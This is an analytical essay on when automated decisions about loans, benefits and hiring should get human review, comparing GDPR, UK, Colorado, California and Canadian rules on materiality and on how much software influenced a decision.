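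It identifies three kinds of evidence that, by a bank's own standards, should persuade it to reverse a decision. The first two, wrong data about the person and an overlooked fact that outweighs the rest, arose in the Belfast parent's case. The third is disagreement between equally good models. A bank that trains a model could usually have trained several others that fit the evidence just as well. If some of those would have approved the applicant, she was refused because of an arbitrary choice of model. She can't discover this herself, so the bank would have to run the other models and tell her.

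Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are also pessimistic about counterfactuals. They define contestability as having enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They would let people ask the model several questions of their own. An applicant who suspects that her postcode counted against her could then ask what would have happened with a different one, instead of hearing only about her income. Limiting the number of questions would make the model harder to copy or game.

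All this matters less when the software follows a simple rule. If HMRC had written to the Belfast parent that it had no record of her return from Spain, she would have known what was missing and how to prove she had come back. An appeal-only system is easier to defend for a rule that an official can state in a sentence than for a score built from hundreds of variables. A separate part of the same European law lets people ask to see the data held about them, which will probably be more useful to many appellants than an explanation of the model.

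### What people say they would choose

Cohen and colleagues expected appeals to increase trust. Three of them also worked with a fourth researcher on *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Xia, Tomaino and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster about which kind of review people prefer. In the first study, 295 participants imagined applying for a bank loan and chose between a bank where a human checks decisions before applicants receive them and one where a human checks only if the applicant appeals. When an algorithm made the initial decision, participants preferred the earlier check because they disliked algorithms.

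In the second study, which aimed to change people's preferences, some of the 974 participants read that a human's revision might help them but might also turn a good result into a bad one. This is a fair point, since a check on every decision can take away a loan that the software had approved, whereas people normally appeal only after a refusal. The reminder moved preferences towards appeals. Its effect depended on whether a human or an algorithm had decided first, but this interaction, though statistically clear, explained only about 2% of the variation in answers. The reminder also left out how long an appeal might take, so participants read about a drawback of checking every decision but not about a drawback of appeals.

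Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) report a larger experiment, on job applications, in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers randomly and independently varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected and which safeguards it offered, so they could estimate how much each feature added to a system's chance of being chosen.

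| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A human reconsiders rejections on request | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
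| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

Job seekers valued being able to appeal, but they valued a human decision-maker nearly twice as much. Wang and colleagues found that they valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, although an appeal should matter more when there are more mistakes to correct. People may value being able to object as a matter of respect, or they may have doubted that an appeal would work with an employer whose system was so bad.

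The figures for human decision-makers support the same conclusion. Participants gave almost as much credit to a system in which the AI screens people out first, even though no human reads the applications it rejects. A rejected applicant gains nothing from the human decision-maker in such a system, except perhaps if the system also offers an appeal. People's preferences are a reason to take both safeguards seriously, but they are poor evidence of which one catches more errors.

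Both experiments were hypothetical, and in the hiring study the appeal was free and took no effort. Real applicants would have to find the form, write the letter and wait. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. An organisation that relies on appeals would benefit from measuring how long they take and how many people abandon them partway.

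## How much must be at stake for the person

Almost everyone would let software issue parking permits without a human approving each one, but would want a human to look at the case before software ended someone's disability pension. The difference is materiality, or how much a decision matters to the person it concerns. EDPS (2026) applies this idea in a checklist on human intervention, calling for formal, fail-safe oversight of high-risk decisions and accepting lighter checks for the rest. But a decision can matter in several ways, and only some of them are reasons for a human to review it before it takes effect.

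### Five parts of materiality

| Part | Question about the decision | What it mainly helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | What does the person lose if nobody ever corrects it? | Whether to offer any review |
| Reversibility | How much of that can a later correction restore? | Whether the review must come first |
| Urgency | Does the harm arrive sooner than an appeal could? | Whether the review must come first |
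| Ability to absorb the loss | How long can this person manage in the meantime? | Whether the review must come first |
| Alternatives | Can the person get the same thing elsewhere, in time? | Both |

Suppose a pension provider's software wrongly withholds a £20,000 lump sum from a retired surgeon with savings. Although the sum is large, she loses very little if a human corrects the mistake two months later and adds interest. She should have some way to get the money, but an appeal may be enough, provided she knows about the refusal and is well enough to challenge it.

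Suppose software refuses a visitor's visa to a man whose mother's funeral is on Friday. The only money he loses is the application fee, but if he wins an appeal the following week, he will already have missed the funeral.

The more a person would lose if nobody ever corrected the decision, the more a review of any kind could be worth. The added value of holding the review before the decision takes effect depends on how much of that loss would remain after a successful appeal. That remainder is close to zero for the surgeon and nearly the whole loss for the mourner. It also depends on what the appeal body can award. The commission that reinstated Donnelly, the bus mechanic in the *Loudermill* litigation, did not give him back pay. If it had, the appeal could have repaired his loss in full.

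The remaining parts mostly affect how bad the wait is. If two Belfast parents lose the same weekly payment, one may barely notice while the other runs out of credit on the electricity meter. Alternatives can reduce both the wait and the loss itself. A driver turned down by one car insurer can usually find another the same afternoon, and then has little need of a review.

Urgency is easy to misapply as a reason for human review before a decision takes effect, because the review takes time too. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports that American states paid 97% of unemployment insurance applications on time before the COVID-19 pandemic and fewer than 60% when applications surged. Requiring another official to check each claim would make people wait longer for a first payment. An agency can avoid some of the delay by letting software approve claims and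 having humans check only the proposed refusals, though the people whose claims are checked still wait.

High stakes make it important to prevent mistakes, but that doesn't always favour having a human decide. Martin and colleagues report that in 2022 nearly half of the refusals in SNAP, the American food-aid programme, either resulted from an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice.

### The words in the statutes

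Article 22 of the GDPR applies to solely automated decisions that produce "legal effects" for a person or "similarly significantly" affect them, according to *Automated decision-making*, a glossary entry by the law firm Law & More. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* similarly defines a "significant decision" as one that produces a legal effect for the person or has "a similarly significant effect". Both tests depend on what happens to the person, whatever the sector. Neither gives a sum of money or a length of time, so significance can only be judged by comparison with legal effects, which range from losing a pension to losing a parking permit.

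The US states of Colorado and California instead start with a list of sectors. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares their rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law concerns a "consequential decision" and California's regulations a "significant decision". Both cover financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Colorado also covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

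California and Colorado cover only some decisions in the listed sectors. California's term covers only the "provision or denial" of a service. Colorado's covers decisions that determine "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation" in a listed sector. It also covers decisions about prices and other important terms, if they are reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" someone's access.

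The difference matters to a borrower when a bank's software offers her a mortgage at 9% instead of 5%. On a plain reading, California's wording doesn't cover her complaint, because the bank has provided a loan. Colorado's would cover it if the higher rate made the loan unaffordable for her.

California's rules also leave out many smaller businesses. They apply to a company with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, one that processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or one that earns more than half its revenue by selling or sharing such information. Colorado has no size limit and includes nonprofits. Some limit may be reasonable to spare small firms paperwork, but a company's size doesn't change how much is at stake for the person, such as a tenant who loses a flat.

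### What lists and effect tests miss

A list lets organisations be certain which decisions are covered. An employer who uses software to reject applicants knows that hiring is on the list and doesn't have to guess how badly each applicant needs the job. But the list leaves out harmful decisions in sectors nobody thought to include, and covers harmless ones in the sectors it names.

Martin and colleagues argue that risk may vary more within a field such as benefits than between fields, and that procedure should match the risk, as in *Mathews*. They are thinking mainly of how much the software contributes, since a benefits office may use it to read a scanned form or to refuse a claim outright. But the stakes for the person also vary within a field. The same office decides whether to end a disabled woman's payments and which day of the week to pay her. If a rule required human review of every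 benefits decision, staff would spend time reviewing payment days that they needed for reviewing decisions to end payments.

A test based on how much a decision affects the person can in principle require review of every harmful decision and no harmless ones. But someone has to estimate the effect beforehand, and that is usually the organisation that would have to pay for the review, so it has a reason to conclude that its decisions aren't very significant. A regulator may disagree years later, after the people affected have already been harmed.

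Colorado's clause on prices sensibly combines a list of sectors with an effect test that applies within them. A lawmaker could also write a short list of decisions that always count and apply an effect test to everything else.

All four definitions still depend mainly on how much is at stake. Colorado's word "delay" comes closest to covering harm during a wait, but none of the definitions depends on whether anyone can repair the loss afterwards. They can identify decisions that deserve some protection, but they are much less useful for choosing between a check beforehand and an appeal.

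### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government grades its automated decision systems and sets stricter requirements for those with higher grades. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and was last amended on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive binds most federal departments.

The directive applies to software that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives permits and benefits as examples. The directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18. It also does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit.

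A department answers a questionnaire when it begins to design a system and again before launch. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Data | 55 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
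| Type of decision | 8 |

The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health and finances, along with how long the effects last and how reversible they are. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, concern safeguards such as consultations, audit trails and ways to challenge a decision. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

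| Level | Score | Typical effects | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Software may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Software may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human must make it |

The descriptions of effects and the rule on final decisions appear in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At levels III and IV, that text also requires a human to step in at specific points during the process. The consultation draft for the latest amendment, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the requirement that a human make the final decision and proposed that people also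 check the software's output for accuracy and appropriateness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) still says that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

At levels I and II, software can decide alone, and a person's main protection is the chance to challenge the result. The draft would also have staff take part in quality checks at these levels, with the power to override the system. At every level, departments must tell people how to challenge a decision.

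Other duties increase with the level. At least one expert must review a level II or III system before launch, and a level IV system requires at least two independent reports, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Under the 2023 text, a department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

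By these descriptions, stopping the Belfast parent's child benefit sounds like level II, since the sum is modest and the agency can backdate it. Software could therefore have suspended the benefit, with an appeal afterwards. That is defensible for a parent with savings but a poor arrangement for one without them. The same level applies to both because the directive sets one level for the whole system.

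The scoring also weakens the link between high stakes and a human decision. Impact and type of decision together account for at most 60 of the 169 points, or about 36%. A system with the worst possible answers in both areas and perfect answers everywhere else would land in level II, where no human has to decide. A system with no points in those two areas could reach 109 points, or 64%, and land in level III. Real systems are unlikely to be so lopsided, but the level measures the risk of the whole project, not only what is at stake for the person.

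The deduction for safeguards can also lower a system's level enough that software may make the final decision. A system that scores 95 points, or 56%, is at level III, but the deduction reduces its score to about 81 points, or 48%, which is below that level. This makes some sense, because a good procedure for challenging decisions makes mistakes less harmful. But systems also earn safeguard points for consultations and privacy assessments, which don't get mistakes corrected any sooner.

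Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never found out how long its mistakes last may therefore get a lower level than one that has. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer and would also give departments a reason to find out.

Departments also have to assess software that only helps officials organise their work. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that sorts a backlog of employment insurance recalculations. The model puts cases with a significant effect on claimants or the programme first, so that officers can focus on them. Sorting a queue by importance is a good use of software, but a claimant whose case is wrongly put at the back may wait longer for money she is owed, and she will have no refusal to appeal against.

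### A fishing licence, a phone, a day's work and a million small mistakes

If software wrongly refuses a man a recreational fishing licence where fishing without one is illegal, the refusal seems to have a legal effect. The GDPR's wording sets no minimum size for legal effects, so the refusal may fall under the same article as an automated decision to end his pension. Colorado's list includes only essential government services, and a recreational licence is hardly essential. California's list has no category for it. In Canada, whether the rules apply depends on whether the software exercises anything like judgment or simply checks his age and address.

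The case is easy to judge by the parts of materiality, because the loss is small, he can apply again, and he can find something else to do on Saturday. He should be able to get an official to correct the mistake, but an official does not need to read every refusal before it takes effect.

It is harder to show that the refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract meets the legal tests. Phone service isn't on either American list. Under European law, a company is usually free to refuse a customer, so much depends on whether the effect is "similarly significant". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned such a contract, and the Court of Justice upheld the customer's right to an intelligible explanation.

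Most people in her position could go to another company or buy a prepaid SIM card, so an appeal is enough. That changes if every phone company buys the same credit score, because they may all refuse her for the same reason, leaving her with no real alternative. Even then, having someone at the credit agency check the score before the companies buy it would be a more direct remedy than having a person at each company approve every refusal.

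For a one-day suspension from work, size and timing lead to different conclusions. The worker loses a day's pay, which the employer can easily refund. Both American lists include employment. California's regulations specifically mention suspension, and Colorado's reference to compensation may well include the lost wages.

But the suspension will be over before anyone hears an appeal, so an appeal can only compensate the worker for it. If the suspension stays on his record, it may also count against him the next time, and an employer that refunds the pay may forget to remove the entry. A human check beforehand takes little effort, because his manager can usually ask him what happened, so it is worthwhile even though the loss is small. If the software has flagged a driver as too tired to be safe, the employer can take him off the road at once and pay him until someone has looked into it. The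 Supreme Court suggested suspension with pay in *Loudermill* for employers who saw a serious hazard in keeping someone at work.

Suppose a benefits system underpays a million people by £2 each. Hardly anyone will appeal over £2, and if checking a payment costs £3, checking them all would cost £3 million to recover £2 million. If the stakes are judged by each person's loss, nobody has lost enough to justify a human's time, yet the agency has kept £2 million it owes to claimants.

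An audit is the right response to that error because, once auditors find the fault, the agency can correct the software and repay everyone without waiting for them to ask. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments might reassess a system more often when it handles many cases or affects many people.

A small error can also seriously harm a few of the million. If the fault overstates everyone's income by £2 a month, and one person in a thousand is within £2 of the limit for some other benefit, a thousand people lose that benefit altogether. Their cases are material and deserve individual review. An audit that reports only the average error of £2 would miss them.

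### When nobody knows how much the person can bear

Applying these tests requires facts that the organisation often doesn't have. HMRC did not know which families could manage without child benefit, and the agency that stopped Eldridge's payments may not have known that his home depended on them. The objection to using materiality as the trigger for a prior check is that it depends on the person's circumstances, which may become clear only after the harm has happened.

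An agency can set a default for each category of payment and let people claim urgency. For instance, it might always have a human review the case before it stops a means-tested payment, but offer only notice and an appeal for other payments. If losing one of those other payments would put someone in serious trouble, they could say so during the notice period, and a human would then examine the case before the money stopped. Eldridge could have told the agency about his mortgage. This would work better than investigating everyone's finances before deciding, which would be slow and intrusive and would mean more forms for people who already struggle with them. American health insurers already treat urgent requests separately from ordinary ones, though there the urgency is medical.

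Everyone might claim that their case is urgent, much as Powell feared that everyone would ask for a hearing, but they would have less reason to do so if the claim brought a faster review without prolonging the payments. A review within three days would greatly help an eligible tenant whose rent is due on Friday, but would do little for someone with a hopeless case. If the agency misses its own deadline, it should keep paying until the review is done, which would give it a good reason to be on time.

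How much proof an agency should demand can depend on how serious a mistake would be. A month of child benefit is a modest sum, so the agency could take a parent's word that she needs it. For a much larger sum, it could reasonably ask for a rent demand or a hospital letter.

A harder problem is that people have to know they can claim urgency. The Michigan claimants who never opened their online accounts would not have claimed it there either, and someone in a mental health crisis may be least able to explain why the matter can't wait. An agency can partly make up for this by using its own records. If they show that a claimant receives a means-tested benefit or has previously asked for emergency help, the agency can treat the case as urgent without a request. Where it has no such information, it can infer very little from silence about how well the person is coping. The default for a category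 should therefore allow for people who won't reply. If many of them would lose something that back pay can't restore, a human should review the case before the decision takes effect.

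## How large a part the technology must play

Suppose software rejects one applicant for a warehouse job, and a manager rejects another applicant for the same job after reading her application. Both lose the same opportunity, so the two decisions are equally material. Many laws nevertheless give only the first applicant a right to human review. They distinguish the decisions by substantiality, which is how large a part the technology played in each.

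Whether the technology played a substantial part in a decision is harder to observe than whether the decision has a material effect. A job applicant knows how badly she needs the job, but she usually can't tell whether the manager read her answers or only the score beside them. The manager may not know how much the score influenced the decision either.

### One hiring score under five thresholds

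The narrowest threshold covers only decisions that software makes without real human help. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Britain's reformed version defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as quoted in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*.

CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, points out that California's regulations cover technology that would "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. This definition makes "substantially replace" nearly as narrow as "solely", though the phrase sounds much broader.

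A wider threshold is whether the AI's output was a main reason for the decision. In its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to take extra precautions with AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects. The output can be a principal basis even if a human reads every file.

"Substantial factor" covers more decisions, because a decision can have several substantial factors and no principal one. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Colorado repealed that law before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when an output "materially influences" a decision. The output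 must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome.

The everyday meanings of "substantial factor" and "material influence" are a poor guide to how much each covers. Under the 2024 law, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a "substantial factor" only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it. "Material influence" is a stricter test because the output must actually affect the outcome. Colorado's Department of Law has since proposed two readings of the new test. The stricter one reuses the term "substantial factor" but gives it a more demanding meaning. The looser one covers any output whose effect is more than trivial.

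Suppose hiring software gives an applicant 48 out of 100. The table shows which thresholds would probably cover her rejection, depending on how the employer used the score. The table uses the newer meaning of "substantial factor."

| How the employer used the score | Solely automated | Substantially replaces | Principal basis | Substantial factor | More than trifling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejected everyone below 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
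| A manager clicked "reject" for everyone below 50 without opening the files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A manager studied her file but gave the score the most weight | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score counted as much as an interviewer's | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| The score counted for a tenth of the total | No | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A manager recorded a rejection before seeing the score | No | No | No | No | No |

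The equal weighting comes from an example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), where an employer has to tell a rejected candidate how it combined the two scores.

Even a score with a small weight can decide the result. Suppose a job applicant needs a total of 60, with the interview counting for 90% and the software's score for 10%. Her interviewer gives her 61 and the software gives her 48, so her total is 59.7 and she is rejected. If the software had given her 52, her total would have been 60.1 and she would have passed. A threshold based on the relative weight of the factors would probably not cover her case, but one based on whether the output changed the result would.

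### How a click can remove a right

Under the "solely" threshold, an employer that meaningfully involves a human in the decision no longer has to give applicants a human review on request. This is fair if a manager really considers each application, because the applicant gets human consideration before the decision instead of after it. But if the manager only clicks a button, the applicant may get no human consideration at either point.

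Legally, the click shouldn't exempt the employer from Article 22. European guidelines, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes, state that an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement". But the employer is the first to judge whether its own process counts as automated. If it wrongly decides that the process doesn't, it won't tell rejected applicants about their rights, and they have little reason to suspect a mistake.

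The ICO found that this happens. Most of the employers it dealt with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that these employers were making solely automated decisions in practice. They usually told managers to look at candidates' scores on a dashboard and choose manually who went through. But they couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and managers often seemed unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates at all.

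In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she made the final click and could have opened their answers. The candidates who most need someone to catch a mistake therefore get the least human attention.

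This also means that a single hiring process can be automated for one applicant and not for another, depending on what the manager did with each file. The employer may not have recorded this. The employer also cannot count the specialists who chose the score's weightings as human involvement, because they did their work long before this applicant applied and could not affect her result.

The ICO says employers can either involve a human meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or accept that they are automating decisions and provide the legal safeguards. The second option may be more honest and take less staff time. With 5,000 applicants, reading each application for five minutes takes about 417 hours. If software rejects people and 250 of them ask for a human review, spending fifteen minutes on each takes under 63 hours. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company,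 in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported that they already automated rejections entirely.

Most applicants would do better under an honest system of automated rejection with an appeal than under a manager who never opens their files. But an applicant who doesn't ask for a review gets no human attention in either case.

### What regulators count as meaningful

If a manager's involvement can cancel a right, it matters what counts as meaningful involvement. Regulators and lawmakers have settled on broadly similar requirements. Colorado's apply when a human reviews a decision on request, but they are also useful for judging earlier involvement.

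| | Authority | Evidence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Can alter the decision before it applies | Considers whether the automated result was appropriate | Has the competence and discretion to depart from it |
| California | Can make or change the decision | Analyses the output and any other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Colorado | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Considers the available primary evidence | Has training, understands the output's limits and "does not default" to it |
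| Dutch regulator | Can go against the algorithm | Considers all relevant data, including facts the algorithm lacks | Has enough skill and insight to use discretion |

The Dutch criteria, published as a consultation draft in March 2025, give the most useful guidance on what a human should add. An algorithm might read a misplaced comma as a suspiciously large payment, where a person would spot the typing error. It might count an empty address field against an applicant whose address is protected. In another example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and an assessor notices that he had been at the dentist. If an assessor cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still be solely automated, however long she spends on it.

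A reviewer's employer can also narrow her discretion without changing her formal powers. The Dutch draft gives the example of a hypothetical firm that handles claims for insurers and instructs its assessors not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. The assessors are still allowed to overrule the algorithm, but they know they will face consequences if they do so often.

The draft doesn't assume that human judgment is better. Assessors have biases too, and asking someone for more information can burden them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also thinks meaningful intervention is generally easier to arrange for simple rules than for machine learning, because an assessor can follow how a simple rule reached its result.

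Most of these criteria describe what a human can do. A manager can have the authority, the training and the whole file and still follow the score, as the experiments on deference suggest many people would. Colorado's requirement that the reviewer not default to the output concerns behaviour, but it is hard to enforce because a reviewer who agrees after careful thought leaves the same record as one who agrees out of habit.

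The Dutch examples suggest a partial test. An employer could count how often assessors used something the software did not have, such as a phone call, a second record or the applicant's own explanation. If that never happened in 1,000 cases, it would be hard to believe the assessors were doing more than repeating the software's work. A count above zero would show that they sometimes used other information, but it wouldn't prove that they were deciding well.

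### When the score itself is the decision

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case in which one company ran the software and another employed the human. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving a negative credit assessment from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the assessment and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

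On SCHUFA's account, the lender had made the decision, so any rights OQ had would have been against the lender, which couldn't explain the score as the agency could. The lender could also say that a member of staff had considered the application, in which case the refusal wasn't solely automated.

The Court closed that gap by giving "decision" a broad meaning. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse a loan. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company must comply even if nobody complains.

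After the judgment, a nominal human reviewer, such as a bank employee who approves whatever the score indicates, no longer keeps the whole process outside Article 22, because the article already applies to the agency's score. The judgment also adds a broader threshold to a law that appears to cover only fully automated decisions. The scoring must be fully automated, but the bank's decision need not be, as long as the bank relies heavily enough on the score.

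Suppose a testing company owns the hiring software, and its clients reject nearly everyone who scores below 50. By the Court's reasoning, the testing company has probably made an automated decision about an applicant who scores 48. This is less certain if the clients reject 70% of low scorers, because the Court did not say how heavily a company must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The problem is different when an employer builds its own score, because the same organisation can explain the score and makes the decision. In that case, the ICO's approach of asking what the manager actually did seems more direct.

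Calling the score a decision doesn't by itself get the applicant the loan. A human at the credit agency can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but only the lender can reconsider the application. So OQ's best remedy would be a corrected score and a lender willing to consider it.

### Colorado and the smallest influence that counts

Colorado lawmakers avoided the problem of humans who decide in name only by covering software that helps with a decision as well as software that makes it. Senate Bill 26-189 applies to outputs that "make, guide, or assist" a decision and materially influence it. An output can affect the outcome by ranking or scoring people, recommending a result or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The law also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, although a "summary" that includes a prediction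 about the applicant may be covered.

The law does not define "de minimis", so the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions in August and asked the public to choose. Under Standard 1, the low option, a factor is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor does not become de minimis merely because others mattered more. Under Standard 2, the high option, a factor is de minimis if it is not a substantial factor, and it may qualify if independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

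In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, Fisher Phillips expects the low option to cover an AI recommendation that has only a small influence on the decision. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) suggests that it would be easier under the high option for companies to argue that the law doesn't apply to them.

Both options presume that an output, such as a score or recommendation, materially influences a decision if it concerns the individual, if the decision-maker saw it or it filtered what she saw, and if the decision agrees with it. The employer can then rebut this presumption with evidence, and the options differ most at this step.

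Suppose a manager sees the score of 48, then rejects the candidate for good reasons she finds in the application and interview notes. Under Standard 1, the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that she recorded her own view before the score was available, that she never looked at the score, that she decided against it, or that a documented rule, such as a minimum grade, settled the matter. None of these applies here, so the employer would need other persuasive evidence that her judgment was independent.

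Under Standard 2 the employer would probably succeed. It would have to show that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information, that this information supported the rejection, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide. She could meet all three requirements after seeing the score, even if it had changed her mind, as the machine's answer did for many people in the experiments on deference. The recorded judgment in Standard 1 is better evidence, and recording it adds little work if the manager is already reading the file.

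The Department chose Standard 2 for its interim draft of 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber had asked for that standard in September but still objected to the presumption, because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger it. Crenshaw complained that the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and confuses correlation with causation.

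If software recommends rejecting 90% of applicants and a manager who ignores it also rejects 90%, the two will agree in about 82% of cases by chance. In hiring, where most applicants are rejected, agreement is therefore weak evidence that the software influenced the manager.

But the presumption applies only where the manager saw the output or it filtered what she saw, and the employer can rebut it. Without the presumption, applicants who know only that they were turned down would have to prove what the manager was thinking. The employer knows what she read and in what order, so it seems fairer to ask the employer for a record, particularly since Standard 2 is easy to satisfy.

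The Chamber also wants Colorado to exclude tools that apply cut-offs humans chose in advance, because such tools exercise no discretion. HMRC used roughly this kind of tool to search for absences of twelve weeks or more, and most of the families whose payments it suspended as a result were eligible. A fixed rule can do as much harm as a machine-learning score when the data behind it are wrong.

SIFMA, which represents securities firms, asked the Department to accept that software doesn't materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for a human to review (SIFMA 2026). Cigna describes its PxDx system similarly. Someone whose claim goes to a doctor hasn't lost anything yet and may even benefit from the attention, but the doctor receives a claim that software has already marked as doubtful. SIFMA is probably right if she starts again from the medical evidence. If she treats that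 mark as a reason to refuse the claim, the software has influenced the result without recommending anything.

Consumer groups worried about the opposite error. In July, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay supported the law's definition of material influence in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) and asked for examples showing that a human "rubber stamp" doesn't exempt a decision. In October, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them would let companies that use these systems keep avoiding responsibility.

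The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for adopting rules. The state does not appear to have published final rules by early December 2026, so the October choice of Standard 2 could still change. The Chamber wants businesses to have at least another year to comply. It says the Attorney General has offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" in the meantime.

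### Whether a smaller part justifies a weaker review

All these thresholds are based on the assumption that people need less protection as the technology's part shrinks. The best argument for this is that a human has already judged the case. If a manager has read the application properly, the applicant has had the real-time review she would not have had in a machine-only process, and a second reading would often repeat the first. An employer that pays for careful reading should also have lighter duties, because it has less reason to pay for it if its duties are the same either way.

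Equal treatment is also a concern. When a manager rejects someone without using software, that person often has no right to a second opinion. It would be strange if she gained that right because the manager had glanced at a score that didn't affect the decision.

The contrary argument is that software can influence a person's judgment without the person noticing. It may already have chosen which applications the manager reads. Even when she interviews an applicant herself, a score can change her view of him. The Dutch regulator gives the example of an assessor who concludes from an interview that an applicant lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm gave his cover letter a 9 for leadership. The assessor may start to doubt herself, because her impression is harder to justify than a precise score. The software helps the applicant in that example, but a score of 2 could hurt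 someone who had interviewed well.

The point about equal treatment also doesn't account for how many people a software error can affect. A scoring tool that marks applicants down for career breaks can harm people at every employer that buys it, while a manager with the same odd dislike harms those who apply to her. That is a reason to protect people from a score even when it had a modest weight in each decision.

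An employer could measure a score's influence by randomly hiding it from managers on half of, say, 400 applications that the software scored below 50. Suppose managers reject 70% of applicants when they can see the score and 45% when they can't. Then for every 100 low-scoring applicants whose score the managers saw, at least 25 were rejected because of it. This would answer the Chamber's complaint about correlation and be far better evidence than a manager's assurance that she had kept an open mind.

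But the experiment wouldn't reveal which 25 of the 70 rejected applicants the score had harmed. The employer could offer an appeal to all 70 or to none, and offering none would deny a remedy to people it knew had been harmed. If the score had less influence, fewer applicants would be affected, but they would be no easier to identify.

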